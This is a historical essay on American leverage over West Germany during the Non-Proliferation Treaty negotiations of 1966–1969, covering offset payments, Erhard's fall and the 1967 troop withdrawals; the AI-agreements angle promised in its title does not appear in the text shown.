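# US leverage over West Germany and Bonn's fear of superpower "atomic complicity", 1966–1969, with its bearing on US–China AI agreements

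## West Germany, the United States and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspection of their civil nuclear work. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out its central articles together. West Germany, governed from Bonn, had no nuclear weapons and relied on American troops and warheads for its defence against the Soviet Union. Its nuclear future worried Washington and Moscow more than any other country's. Bonn took nearly seventeen months to sign after the treaty opened and did not ratify it until 1975. The delay arose from a long dispute, both with Washington and within the West German government, over what the country was giving up and who had made that decision.

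Two chancellors from the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) held office while the superpowers were writing the treaty. Ludwig Erhard, who governed until late 1966, had staked his prestige on a shared NATO nuclear force. His successor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, led a "grand coalition" of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD). Willy Brandt, the SPD leader, was Kiesinger's foreign minister and became chancellor after the election of September 1969. Franz Josef Strauss, the CSU chairman and a former defence minister, was Kiesinger's finance minister. He led the opposition to the treaty because he feared that Germany would be "boxed in", as Payne (2026) puts it in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*.

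US President Lyndon Johnson wanted both the NPT and a steady ally in Bonn. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, signed the treaty for the United States. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave his name to the NATO committee from which allied nuclear planning grew. George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, dealt with both chancellors.

### The promise of 1954

West Germany had already accepted limits on nuclear weapons when it joined the Western alliance. In the autumn of 1954 nine governments met in London to settle the terms on which West Germany would regain its sovereignty, rearm and enter NATO. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared there that the Federal Republic would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons "in its territory". He also accepted supervision by the Brussels Treaty Organization, a West European defence pact that West Germany was about to join. The full text,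 printed in Ismay's *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, allows Adenauer's parallel promises on certain other arms to be relaxed by a two-thirds vote, but provides no such procedure for the ban on atomic weapons.

Because of the words "in its territory", Bonn could still acquire nuclear weapons from abroad or help another country build them there, as Schrafstetter points out in *The Long Shadow of the Past*. Joint production was possible for a time. According to Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, France secretly offered in 1957 to develop and produce warheads with West Germany. In practice, the London terms narrowed the gap by also obliging members to report imports of the controlled arms and let an agency check their stocks. Krieger doubts that West German leaders ever aimed at an independent arsenal or could have obtained one. He thinks they might have had a nuclear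 force held with NATO's consent, and the later fight over the NPT mostly concerned this sort of option, a share rather than a national bomb.

### American warheads and the fleet that never sailed

Many American nuclear weapons were stationed in West Germany. The first ones reached Europe in September 1954, and by 1960 the stockpile there ran into the thousands, according to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. In March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, agreed to equip the country's army with weapons systems that could deliver nuclear warheads. Under this dual-key arrangement, West German units would operate the launchers, while American personnel kept custody of the warheads and only the American president could release them. McGhee called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", a remark reproduced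 by the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. His description is accurate only if it counts all the nuclear weapons on West German soil, regardless of who could fire them.

Bonn was troubled by its lack of control over the use of nuclear weapons. NATO's plans in the 1950s called for using them early and heavily, often on German territory. Krieger writes that a West German government would have had practically no advance knowledge of when or where a strike would come, and that such a war would probably have destroyed the country it was meant to defend. Adenauer therefore wanted West Germany to take part in making the alliance's nuclear strategy.

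Washington's most ambitious answer was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of surface ships armed with nuclear missiles, jointly owned and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. The Eisenhower administration put the idea to the allies in December 1960, and President Kennedy made it public two years later. The fleet would have given Bonn a limited share in nuclear defence and was also meant to keep Bonn from wanting more. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one reason for the fleet was to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*.

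The Soviet government did not believe that the fleet would curb West German interest in nuclear weapons. Georgi Kornienko, a Soviet diplomat, argued that physical contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", and Moscow refused to sign any non-proliferation agreement while the fleet remained possible. Britain and France also disliked the plan. According to Schrafstetter, the United States decided in December 1964 to "gradually bury" it.

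The United States took almost two years to abandon the idea of a jointly owned nuclear force. State Department officials were still reluctant to accept a treaty that ruled it out, because they did not want to alienate Bonn, and American negotiators kept the option open in their drafts until the autumn of 1966. Then, during one week in September, American and Soviet negotiators met at the Waldorf Astoria in New York and worked out language that excluded it. The allies instead got a permanent NATO body for nuclear planning and consultation, which would give West Germany a say in the plans but no share in owning the weapons.

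### What the treaty required

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In Article II, every other party undertakes not to make nuclear weapons or receive them "directly, or indirectly" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article III requires these non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

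In return, Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear research, and Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Non-nuclear states open their reactors to inspectors, but vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the treaty has no procedure for verifying what the nuclear powers do.

American officials read Articles I and II narrowly, which protected most of what NATO already did. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department briefing (Malin, 1967), includes a set of interpretations from April 1967. Under these, the ban covers bombs and warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carry them. It does not affect allied nuclear planning. Nor does it affect American weapons on allied soil, because these stay under American control unless the allies decide to go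 to war. A European federation could inherit the British or French arsenal if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy, but anything short of a federation could not receive warheads. West Germany would therefore keep the 1958 arrangements but lose any prospect of expanding them unless Europe became a federal state.

### Why it bore harder on Bonn

Unlike most signatories, which had never been close to having nuclear weapons, West Germany had the industry to move towards them. American intelligence found no weapons programme there in 1963, but it did find that the government was building a broad civil nuclear industry. By 1966, an estimate put the country within two years of having enough fissile material for a weapon. This capacity made West Germany one of the treaty's main targets. It also meant that inspections would cover a large and growing industry, while the nuclear powers'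 reactors were exempt.

Another objection concerned reunification. Germany had been divided since the war, and some in Bonn believed that the mere possibility of a West German bomb would be useful in a future negotiation with Moscow. Malin thought this lay behind all the other objections. He described a basic and unspoken reluctance to give up access to atomic power "for all time" without any progress on Soviet opposition to a united Germany. The option of building a bomb could be useful in bargaining even if Bonn never meant to build one, and under the NPT West Germany would give up that option without getting anything in return.

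West Germany had made its 1954 promise to allies. Under the NPT it would also be obliged to the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons, and Moscow would gain standing to complain about how Bonn kept its word. In July 1968 Strauss passed on to Brandt a paper, said to come from French friends, which argued that the Soviet government could exploit vague wording in Articles I and II to push Germany towards neutrality. Ambassador Swidbert Schnippenkötter, replying for the foreign ministry, conceded that the vagueness reflected "a quite conscious dissent" between Washington and Moscow. He was himself sceptical of the treaty, but the worry had some basis, because each superpower had left itself room to interpret the text its own way.

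Status mattered throughout the dispute. Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons, while Germany, which had started and lost the last war, accepted a permanently lower rank. Many Christian Democrats had seen the MLF as a way to regain status. In December 1966 the West German ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, complained that the draft articles would rule out every available option for taking part in nuclear defence (*Memorandum of Conversation with West German Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein*, 1966). Malin also recorded resentment that the Americans had settled a draft with Moscow before consulting their allies.

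Other governments also objected to the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts that Brazil saw it as an affront to its sovereignty and that Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option. Unlike either country, West Germany was on the front line of the Cold War, with thousands of foreign warheads nearby and a divided nation to reunite.

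Bonn's leaders were divided over signing the treaty, but not into supporters and opponents of the treaty itself. An American diplomat reported in November 1967 that he could not name a single supporter of it in the country's leadership, a circle he put at 50 or 60 people, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Brandt argued to Kiesinger in July 1968 that West Germany should sign because the credibility of the government's policy of détente depended on it. Strauss had told Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would fight the treaty and that accession was unthinkable while he remained in the cabinet. Kiesinger put off the decision until the 1969 election ended his chancellorship.

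### Dates

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 1954 | Adenauer renounces the production of nuclear weapons on West German soil |
| September 1966 | Erhard visits Washington to seek relief on payments for American troops |
| December 1966 | Kiesinger forms the grand coalition |
| February 1967 | Kiesinger accuses the superpowers of "atomic complicity" |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington |
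| 28 November 1969 | West Germany signs, under Chancellor Brandt |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany ratifies |

Bonn was partly responsible for the long gap between signing and ratifying the treaty. In a note accompanying its signature, it made ratification depend on talks between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, about who would inspect what (US Embassy Bonn telegram, 1969).

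### Leverage, and what resembles it

Leverage is the ability to change an ally's choice by making something it needs depend on that choice. In the London settlement of 1954, for example, the Western allies would grant Bonn neither the army nor the place in NATO it wanted until Adenauer had renounced nuclear production.

Linkage is narrower and means making one issue explicitly conditional on another. At the same London conference, the United States, Britain and France declared that any government that endangered the alliance by using force in violation of the United Nations Charter would lose its NATO guarantee and any military aid. They had just taken note of Adenauer's promise never to reunite Germany by force, so they clearly meant West Germany. Weaker states can link issues too, as Bonn did when it tied ratification to the Euratom talks.

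A threat can only work if its target hears of it. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if Germany began a weapons programme the United States would have to reconsider its guarantees to station forces in Europe and might have to "haul out". This is reasonable evidence of what an American president was prepared to contemplate, but Thorneycroft's record does not prove that Bonn ever received the message.

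An inducement is a benefit offered in return for a desired choice. The proposed Multilateral Force (MLF) was an inducement that would have given West Germany a share in a common nuclear force so that it would not seek its own.

A country can depend on an ally without the ally setting any conditions. *The Persistent Legacy*, a working paper on West Germany's nuclear position, describes the country's "fundamental dependence" on a security framework backed by the United States, which the 1954 promise prolonged. A dependent ally may give way without being pressed, because it can imagine the consequences of refusing. An American troop cut during the treaty talks is therefore not, by its timing alone, evidence of pressure to sign. It would be evidence only if someone had tied the cut to the signature in a way that Bonn could recognise. The lack of an explicit condition does not rule out pressure,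 though, since a protector may never need to state one if its ally is frightened enough.

West German leaders feared abandonment, meaning that the United States would withdraw its forces or fail to honour its guarantee. The military reason for this fear was the Soviet ability to strike American cities, which the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had made clear. A president might not be willing to sacrifice New York to defend Hamburg. American strategy in the 1960s deepened the doubt, because Washington now wanted to delay the use of nuclear weapons and leave time for negotiation. This was sensible for Americans but less reassuring for West Germans, who lived where the fighting would start.

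The written promises also gave cause for worry. In 1954 the British committed four divisions and a tactical air force to the Continent, with exceptions for an overseas emergency and for strain on their finances. The Americans did not commit to a specific number of troops. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said only that he was inclined to recommend that the president give an assurance that the United States would keep in Europe such units "as may be necessary and appropriate" while a threat lasted. Washington could therefore cut its forces in Germany a good deal without breaking its word.

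American officials also feared alienating West Germany. Schrafstetter quotes a State Department memorandum, "Dangers from a Psychotic Germany", which warned that a Germany shut out by the Western nuclear powers might "embark on a romantic but destructive adventure with the East". If that was right, pressing Bonn too hard risked driving it towards Moscow.

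## Offset payments and the fall of Chancellor Erhard

Some American officials worried about alienating Bonn, but others pressed it hard for offset payments. These were West German purchases, mainly of American arms, meant to balance the foreign-exchange cost of keeping US troops in Germany. By 1966 Bonn could no longer pay in full, and word had spread that the Pentagon would withdraw troops in proportion to the shortfall. The quarrel contributed to the fall of Chancellor Erhard. The offset dispute is also an obvious place to look for evidence of whether Washington ever used its troops as leverage to get West Germany to join the NPT.

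### How offset worked

American soldiers in Germany were paid in dollars and spent much of their pay in marks. When a soldier changed $100, a German bank gave him about 400 marks and passed the dollars on to the Bundesbank, the West German central bank. The US Army added to this flow whenever it paid German workers or suppliers. The Bundesbank could keep the dollars as a reserve or ask the US Treasury to exchange them for gold at a fixed price. Each year the troops stayed therefore added to foreign claims on a limited American gold stock.

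Under offset, the defence ministry in Bonn bought American weapons with dollars, which sent the money that US troops had spent in West Germany back to the United States. American taxpayers still covered the soldiers' wages, and Bonn kept the weapons, but many West Germans resented the arrangement. Martin Hillenbrand, the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Bonn in 1966, recalled in an interview, *Martin Hillenbrand ca. 1985* (1985), that it "smacked of occupation costs", the bills that a defeated Germany had once paid to its occupiers.

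The American purpose was financial from the start. *Memorandum from McNamara to Secretaries of Military Departments* (July 1962) set a target of cutting the Defense Department's net drain on the balance of payments to $1 billion by fiscal year 1966. McNamara wanted to do this without reducing American military power abroad, and arms sales to a rich ally served both aims. Henry Kuss of the Pentagon and Charles Sullivan of the Treasury flew to Bonn to arrange the deals. According to Zimmermann's *Money and Security* (2002), the American embassy felt bypassed and warned that nobody was considering the politics. By August 1962 its officers had concluded that the State Department was no longer trying to keep up with "the machinations of Messrs. Kuss and Sullivan".

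### Why Bonn could not pay in full

The agreements ran for two years and set targets for both orders and payments, but even the main figure could be unclear. In July 1963, Kuss and Brandin's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* addressed a complaint from Bonn about a joint report that officials had just signed. The embassy could not tell from the report whether West Germany would pay $1,300 million or $1,000 million over the next two years.

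Von Hassel, the West German defence minister, and McNamara signed a protocol in 1964 that set the targets for the following period, which ended on 30 June 1967. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara* reproduces a recorded call of 26 September 1966 in which McNamara told Johnson that the troops' foreign-exchange costs had averaged $725 million a year in 1965 and 1966. With nine months of the agreement left, Johnson said that the United States was $650 million short because of the Germans, a shortfall of nearly a full year's costs.

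McNamara expected the bill to grow, because German prices and American military pay were both rising. The West Germans were offering a five-year arrangement from 1967 at a much lower level:

| | Million dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| Average foreign-exchange cost, 1965 and 1966 | 725 |
| McNamara's forecast for the next five years | 850 |
| What Bonn offered to offset | 350 |
| Remaining gap | 500 |

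At four marks to the dollar, offsetting the whole $850 million would have taken 3.4 billion marks a year. Bonn planned to spend 18.5 billion marks on defence in 1967, so more than 18 per cent of that would have gone to American suppliers.

Zimmermann, in *The Culmination of the Burden-Sharing Conflict* (2002), writes that most of the West German officials who handled offset already knew in early 1965 that full offset through arms purchases would be practically impossible after 1967. It soon became clear that Bonn could reach the existing targets, if at all, only by counting non-military purchases, which the Americans had always resisted. In March 1966 ministers and Bundesbank officials concluded that they could not honour the agreement without a supplementary budget later in the year.

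In July 1966 Ambassador McGhee reviewed the disputes between the two governments in his *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. He reported that the Germans were behind on payments, even counting a promised prepayment of a billion marks, and "badly behind" on orders. They believed that Washington was trying to make them buy arms they considered unnecessary.

Britain also wanted offset payments. In *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Harkort*, a memorandum for the West German foreign ministry dated 30 September, Harkort (1966) put the foreign-exchange cost of British troops at 860 million marks a year. He proposed offsetting up to 70 per cent of that, about 600 million marks, which would require 250 to 350 million marks of new budget money annually. He feared that London would withdraw combat troops unilaterally if the cabinet refused. Bonn was so short of cash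 that a senior colleague told a Sudanese envoy the same day that it could perhaps commit only half of 110 million marks in promised aid immediately.

### The assurance that Rusk did not give

McNamara met von Hassel in May 1966. Within weeks it was common knowledge in Bonn that McNamara had threatened to withdraw American troops in proportion to any shortfall in West Germany's offset payments. He never said so in public, and no other senior American official confirmed it. If he did make the threat, it was linkage in the strict sense, delivered directly to the minister responsible for the payments.

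Secretary of State Rusk was more conciliatory. On 27 May he told reporters that American forces would stay "as long as they are needed and wanted" and that he did not expect to withdraw any major units. He met Erhard on 9 June. The next day the chancellor told a press conference that Rusk had given him an assurance, and said that the presence of American troops was an obligation in itself and "cannot be directly linked to German purchases of weapons in America".

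McGhee pointed out in *Telegram From the Mission in Berlin to the Department of State* that the almost verbatim minutes contained no statement by Rusk on troop levels or their relationship to offset. Erhard had raised the matter himself, and Rusk had not confirmed a link. The chancellor apparently took this silence for agreement. McGhee called his conduct "not cricket" but did not suspect a calculated deception. Erhard needed something to counter a stream of press stories from Washington about troop cuts.

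The 1964 protocol left Erhard in a weak position. His own defence minister had agreed to the targets, so he could not deny that West Germany had an obligation to the United States. His only remaining argument was that West Germany would not lose American protection if it missed a target, and he needed an American to support it. Rusk probably could not do so without openly contradicting McNamara.

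McNamara then kept the subject in the newspapers. On 11 June he said publicly, "I never consider the termination clause until we are ready to invoke it." He did not mention proportional cuts, but *Die Welt*, a leading West German daily, ran an article headed "McNamara's heavy hand". McGhee complained to Rusk that it was "not credible that there be a separate McNamara policy" on such an important issue. Strong private pressure to meet the offset had been "reasonably effective" in the past, he wrote, and Johnson should apply it again. He only hoped that the president would, as before, demand payment without making McNamara's threat of proportional cuts.

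Georg von Lilienfeld, a senior diplomat at the West German embassy in Washington, reported on 20 September that Defence Secretary McNamara seemed taken aback by the German press. McNamara told him that he had not meant his words as pressure, only as a warning of how Congress would react if Bonn appeared unwilling to do more. Mike Mansfield, who led Johnson's own party in the Senate, had drafted a resolution calling for substantial troop cuts in Europe. In a telegram to the foreign ministry, Lilienfeld (1966) judged that offset payments were the administration's most convincing argument against the resolution. But McNamara himself also wanted to bring some of the troops home.

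### A threat with two possible uses

In August, Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy special assistant for national security affairs, asked what the threat was supposed to achieve. He called the existing tactics "no weapons offset/no troops" in *Briefing Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He saw that they could be useful even if Bonn did not pay, because financial pressure might "maneuver the Germans into asking us to cut troops". Washington could then move to a cheaper arrangement, including dual-basing, under which units live in the United States but remain assigned to Germany. American generals and their friends in Congress would find it hard to object if the Germans had asked for the change.

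Bator advised against this. He thought Bonn would certainly refuse another agreement to offset everything by buying weapons, and Washington would then have to carry out its threat or back down. Unqualified support for Erhard had fallen in the polls from 44 per cent in April to 30 per cent in July. Abrupt American cuts could topple him and perhaps bring in a "Gaullist" government, closer to President de Gaulle of France and cooler towards the United States. Bator preferred to give Bonn more ways of paying, such as buying long-term American bonds, and to negotiate troops and money together with the British.

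Kurt Birrenbach, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, had already told the Americans on 2 July that offset could bring down the government, so the White House knew of the risk well before Erhard arrived. On 25 August Johnson proposed three-power talks on troops and their costs. Erhard (1966), in *Letter From Chancellor Erhard to President Johnson*, suggested discussing the proposal during his coming visit and added that Johnson's advice and support would be especially valuable "in the present difficult situation".

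Bonn then passed up a chance to tell Washington in advance what Erhard would propose on offset payments. On 13 September Bator telephoned the West German embassy about rumours that Erhard would bring new proposals; State Department officials had heard that he wanted to stretch out the current payments. Bator asked for advance notice, because otherwise the president would probably be unable to respond. He even suggested an informal message from the chancellor's office to the White House. Rolf Lahr, a state secretary in the foreign ministry, wrote "Keine Vorunterrichtung" (no advance briefing) on Lilienfeld's telegram, and the ministry instructed the embassy accordingly.

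### The visit to Washington

Erhard came to Washington for talks on 26 and 27 September 1966, hoping that a successful meeting with Johnson would strengthen him at home. The State Department's *Summary* of its documents on Germany calls this playing the "American card". The talks began badly. On the first day, the West Germans put off their meetings with McNamara and his colleagues all afternoon, until the Americans cancelled them. McNamara told Johnson that the visitors did not know what they wanted, and that the Americans were not much better off, since each had a different idea.

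At about six o'clock von Hassel telephoned McNamara, asked to come over and brought him a set of proposals. For the current agreement, Bonn would place its remaining orders by 30 June 1967 and add a billion marks to its defence budget. It would cover much of the rest by converting short-term dollar claims into medium-term ones. This would ease the American payments position for a while by tying up dollars that Bonn could otherwise have called in quickly, but Bonn would buy nothing with them. McNamara called it "hocus-pocus" but was inclined to accept it, because he wanted to be able to tell Mansfield that the Germans had met their commitment.

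The offer for the years after 1967 left a gap of $500 million. Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder asked whether Johnson would tell Erhard that no troops should leave before 1969 or 1970. McNamara replied that the president would almost certainly be unwilling to decide this yet.

Johnson told McNamara that they should use the occasion to "make him tell us that he cannot afford to have our troops there". McNamara agreed and said he had already worked on von Hassel in Paris to the same end. Less than a week earlier, McNamara had assured Lilienfeld that he had not meant to apply pressure. The two men were talking privately, and the recording does not prove that Johnson put the point to Erhard that way. McNamara also thought it inconceivable to withdraw all the troops. Even so, Johnson was clearly attracted to the course that Bator had warned him against a month earlier.

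Erhard went home without an agreement on offset. The State Department's historians write that he failed to gain his objectives, and the edition of his party's executive minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, also reports no agreement. American officials had kept asking for more West German help in Vietnam. Only the discussions on improving relations between Bonn and Moscow ended in full accord. According to Obst's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Erhard promised at the White House on 27 September to support the Kennedy Round of world trade negotiations. Rusk had suggested that Johnson raise the idea of a direct communications line to Bonn, but neither this nor the trade negotiations offered any relief for the West German budget.

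On 11 October Johnson announced that the United States, Britain and West Germany would carry out a "searching reappraisal" of the forces they needed in Central Europe and who should pay for them. *The Trilateral Negotiations of 1966-1967* (2002), another chapter of Zimmermann's book, describes this as a fundamental review of Atlantic security and its finances. The reappraisal led to a financial settlement in 1967, after Erhard had left office.

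### How much the refusal mattered

Hillenbrand had no doubt that Johnson had hurt Erhard. He remembered the chancellor coming home "in a state of semi-shock" and called the president's pressure the straw that broke the camel's back. But Hillenbrand was in Bonn at the time and relied on what German participants and journalists said afterwards. He also said Johnson applied most of the pressure at his Texas ranch, although the official record puts the second day's meeting at the White House and Erhard's stay at the ranch in December 1963. Speaking almost twenty years later, he may have merged the two visits. He is more reliable on the mood in Bonn after Erhard's return. He too said that domestic problems had already weakened the chancellor.

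On 14 September Erhard spoke in parliament on a bill to promote economic stability (Bundestag, *Stenographischer Bericht*, 1966), while his government struggled to balance its budget. In late October the Free Democrats, the smaller party in his coalition, withdrew their ministers in a dispute over how to fill the budget gap. His own Christian Democrats then chose Kiesinger as their candidate to replace him.

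Offset payments made both troubles worse. They were among the bills that Bonn could not fit into its budget, and the failure in Washington deprived Erhard of the foreign success he had hoped to show his party. Johnson could have reduced the American bill, but the British claim and the quarrel over taxes and spending would have remained. The fall in the polls that Bator cited also came before the visit, though its causes were not purely domestic, since the West German press had covered the row over McNamara's threat heavily in the same months. Johnson probably hastened the fall of Erhard's government, but it might well have fallen anyway.

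There is also no sign that Washington wanted Erhard gone. Bator had listed the chancellor's fall among the risks of the hard line. He feared a Gaullist successor, who would have been less likely to accept a treaty that the superpowers had written together.

### Offset and the treaty

Bator, McGhee, McNamara and Lilienfeld all discussed offset at length in 1966, but none of them proposed trading it for West German adherence to the NPT. Bator's omission is especially telling because his memorandum dealt with both subjects. Erhard had implicitly asked for a new pledge that Washington would not give up a future joint nuclear force "in order to buy a non-proliferation treaty". Bator advised Johnson that he could leave this unanswered until the visit, or give the reassurance and accept that it would "tend to lock us in on nonproliferation". Bator did not suggest offering Bonn easier payments if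 it dropped its claim to a nuclear force, though he could easily have done so in the same letter.

McGhee's review of July 1966 also treated offset and non-proliferation as separate items on a long agenda. To make the treaty acceptable to Bonn, he wanted to offer an inducement, a place on a new NATO committee with broad powers in nuclear planning. He hoped West Germany would then stop asking for a share in the weapons.

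When West German diplomats connected money with nuclear weapons, they hoped to gain something. Lilienfeld recommended joining the three-power talks partly because Bonn might later use them to revive the question of sharing in a nuclear weapons system. He reported that George Ball, the American under secretary of state, had hinted at this. Moscow wanted the NPT to prevent exactly this kind of sharing, so Ball's hint, if Lilienfeld understood it correctly, worked against West German acceptance of the treaty.

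Washington did connect offset with other demands. The State Department's *Index* to its documents on Germany lists a linkage between offset and West German contributions to the war in Vietnam, but none between offset and the non-proliferation treaty. An index depends on its editors' judgement, but these editors were evidently alert to linkage. The US disarmament agency's chronology of its contacts with Bonn, published by the National Security Archive, also suggests that offset was not linked to the treaty, since its entries for early 1966 concern the wording of the treaty's articles.

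The subjects were discussed most closely together in April 1967, when Johnson met Kiesinger. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between President Johnson and Chancellor Kiesinger* (1967) covers Kiesinger's worries about the NPT and troop withdrawals, and Johnson's complaints about the cost of the troops. Leaders with several disputes will naturally raise them at one meeting, so this is not in itself linkage. But Kiesinger could have drawn the connection himself, because he knew what had happened to Erhard and needed American goodwill on all these points.

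Washington wanted the money, but by insisting on arms purchases it also pushed Bonn to build up its forces. The payments helped Johnson hold off the Senate, and if they failed, McNamara had a reason to bring troops home. These aims all concerned the cost and size of Europe's defence, and American officials pursued them both before there was an NPT for Bonn to sign and after Bonn had signed it. In December 1971, two years after West Germany's signature, Rogers sent Washington the text of a new offset agreement in *Telegram From Secretary of State Rogers to the Department of State*. Bonn undertook to spend 3,950 million marks on American defence goods and services between July 1971 and June 1973. It had still not ratified the NPT, so the date does not rule out every connection between the payments and the treaty, but the demand for payment clearly did not depend on the signature.

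## American troop withdrawals as threat and as fact

In the spring of 1967 the United States decided to withdraw about 35,000 soldiers from West Germany. It was also asking the new government in Bonn to accept the NPT, and many West Germans suspected that both moves reflected waning American interest in Europe. After the quarrel over offset payments, they also had reason to think that Washington might use its troops to pressure Bonn. But American officials and senators wanted fewer soldiers in Germany for several reasons, most of them unrelated to West German policy.

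### Who wanted the troops home

Senator Mansfield introduced his resolution for troop cuts in August 1966. He wanted a smaller American force in Europe and was not trying to get West Germany to sign a treaty. A resolution of the Senate alone only expresses an opinion, so it could not have compelled Johnson to withdraw troops, but it mattered because the Senate also votes on the defence budget.

The administration opposed him. In February 1967 officials in Washington said that NATO as a whole should decide which cuts were prudent given the Soviet threat, according to *N.A.T.O. Troop Strength Talks* (1967), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. They had used this argument for months to resist calls for unilateral cuts in the 225,000-man US Army in Europe. It committed Johnson to a joint decision but not to any number of troops.

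In a memorandum that mentions the American withdrawal from France, Defense Secretary McNamara wrote that he was considering substantial further reductions in ground forces in Europe over several years. He believed that aircraft could carry the men back quickly enough to meet the likely emergencies. The air force was also considering dual-basing for many of its European squadrons, which would move to the United States, return periodically for exercises and be able to redeploy within a few days.

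Dual-basing would reduce the outflow of dollars, because the withdrawn troops would spend their pay at home, but the risk would fall mainly on the Germans. Troops already in Germany would be in the fight from the first day, whatever Washington decided. Under dual-basing, Washington would have to see a crisis coming and then decide to send the withdrawn troops back, perhaps when reinforcements might look provocative to Moscow.

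McNamara's threat over offset payments, by contrast, was meant to change a West German decision. But Bonn could not be sure that paying would keep the troops in place, because McNamara also wanted to bring some of them home.

In September 1966, McNamara assured the West German embassy that he was only giving a warning about American troop cuts. Whether it was a warning or a threat depends on who controlled the cuts. It was a warning if Congress was likely to force them even if Bonn paid, but a threat if McNamara would have left the troops in place once it did.

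West Germans had trouble telling these pressures apart, partly because McNamara argued for the savings, made the threat and also cited the Senate. Other allies added to the alarm, and within a few months all three Western powers with large forces in West Germany had called their future role there into question. In March 1966 President de Gaulle announced that France was taking its forces out of NATO's integrated command, which left the status of the French troops in West Germany in doubt. That summer Britain said it might reduce its own forces there.

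### The trilateral talks

Britain linked troops to money most openly. Under growing financial pressure, it sought to reduce its forces in West Germany unless Bonn agreed to offset their cost, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in its introduction to the American records on Western Europe. Bonn had good reason to believe the threat, because Britain was short of money and its 1954 promise to keep troops on the Continent had included an exception for financial strain.

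In August 1966 Bator summed up the American message to London as "you must not cut", together with good wishes for Britain's bargaining in Bonn. This was awkward because McNamara was threatening Bonn with American cuts at the same time. Bator feared that hasty British withdrawals could start NATO unravelling and increase the pressure in the United States to withdraw troops too. He reported that Johnson's advisers agreed that George Ball and Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, should go to London to argue for delay.

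Bator also wanted the United States to join a commission of British and West German ministers that was to report on the cost of British troops. He advised Johnson to put the American offset on the commission's agenda, because the others would find it patronising if the Americans came only to discuss British costs. Ball favoured a softer line towards Bonn, while McNamara had wanted to keep the hard line. Bator did not know where Rusk stood.

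Johnson chose to negotiate. The official announcement of October 1966, which *The Trilateral Negotiations of 1966-1967* reproduces, put the military questions first. The three governments would assess the threat and the forces they needed, "taking into account changes in military technology and mobility". They would then consider how to share the burden, how the troops affected the American and British balance of payments, and how any remedy would affect the West German budget. The reference to mobility left room for dual-basing, because the negotiators could count airlift as a partial substitute for troops stationed in West Germany. It also let Johnson give a military reason for a cut that he wanted largely on financial grounds.

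Johnson put John McCloy in charge of the American delegation. As US High Commissioner for Germany, McCloy had been the senior American official there in the last years of the occupation. In meetings in Bonn and then Washington, the West Germans strongly resisted paying the full cost, and the British were eager to start withdrawing troops at once. McCloy persuaded the British to wait six months. The United States also pledged to buy an extra $35 million in arms from Britain to head off an immediate cut, while still demanding money from Bonn for the American troops in West Germany.

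The talks recessed at the end of 1966 with Bonn still unwilling to cover the full amount. By then Erhard had fallen and Kiesinger's coalition had just taken office. On 24 February 1967 Johnson discussed the whole question with Rusk and McNamara, and officials said little afterwards about the conclusions. Johnson then instructed McCloy to resume the talks in March.

### The settlement of spring 1967

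The Office of the Historian dates the new offset agreement to April 1967, but its summary of a companion volume on Germany places the settlement in the autumn. The earlier date fits better, because speakers at a conference in Fregene, Italy, were already discussing the result in early May. One of them put the withdrawals at some 35,000 American and 6,000 British soldiers, according to the record of the meeting by IAI (1967), an Italian institute for international affairs.

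| Measure | Effect on payments |
| --- | --- |
| The Bundesbank refrains from converting dollars into gold | Protects the American gold stock but leaves the deficit unchanged |
| West Germany buys US Treasury bonds | Improves the American figures until the bonds fall due |
| About 35,000 American soldiers leave | Reduces American spending in marks |
| About 6,000 British soldiers leave | Reduces British spending in marks |

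Karl Blessing, the Bundesbank's president, made the gold pledge in a letter of 30 March 1967 to William Martin, chairman of the US Federal Reserve. American troops and investment had left large surpluses of dollars in Europe, which central banks could exchange for American gold under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. If the Bundesbank had converted its holdings on a large scale, the American gold reserve would have shrunk, and other holders would have had reason to doubt that the remaining gold could cover their dollars. The Bundesbank's *From our archive* describes the letter as, in effect, a promise not to make such a conversion.

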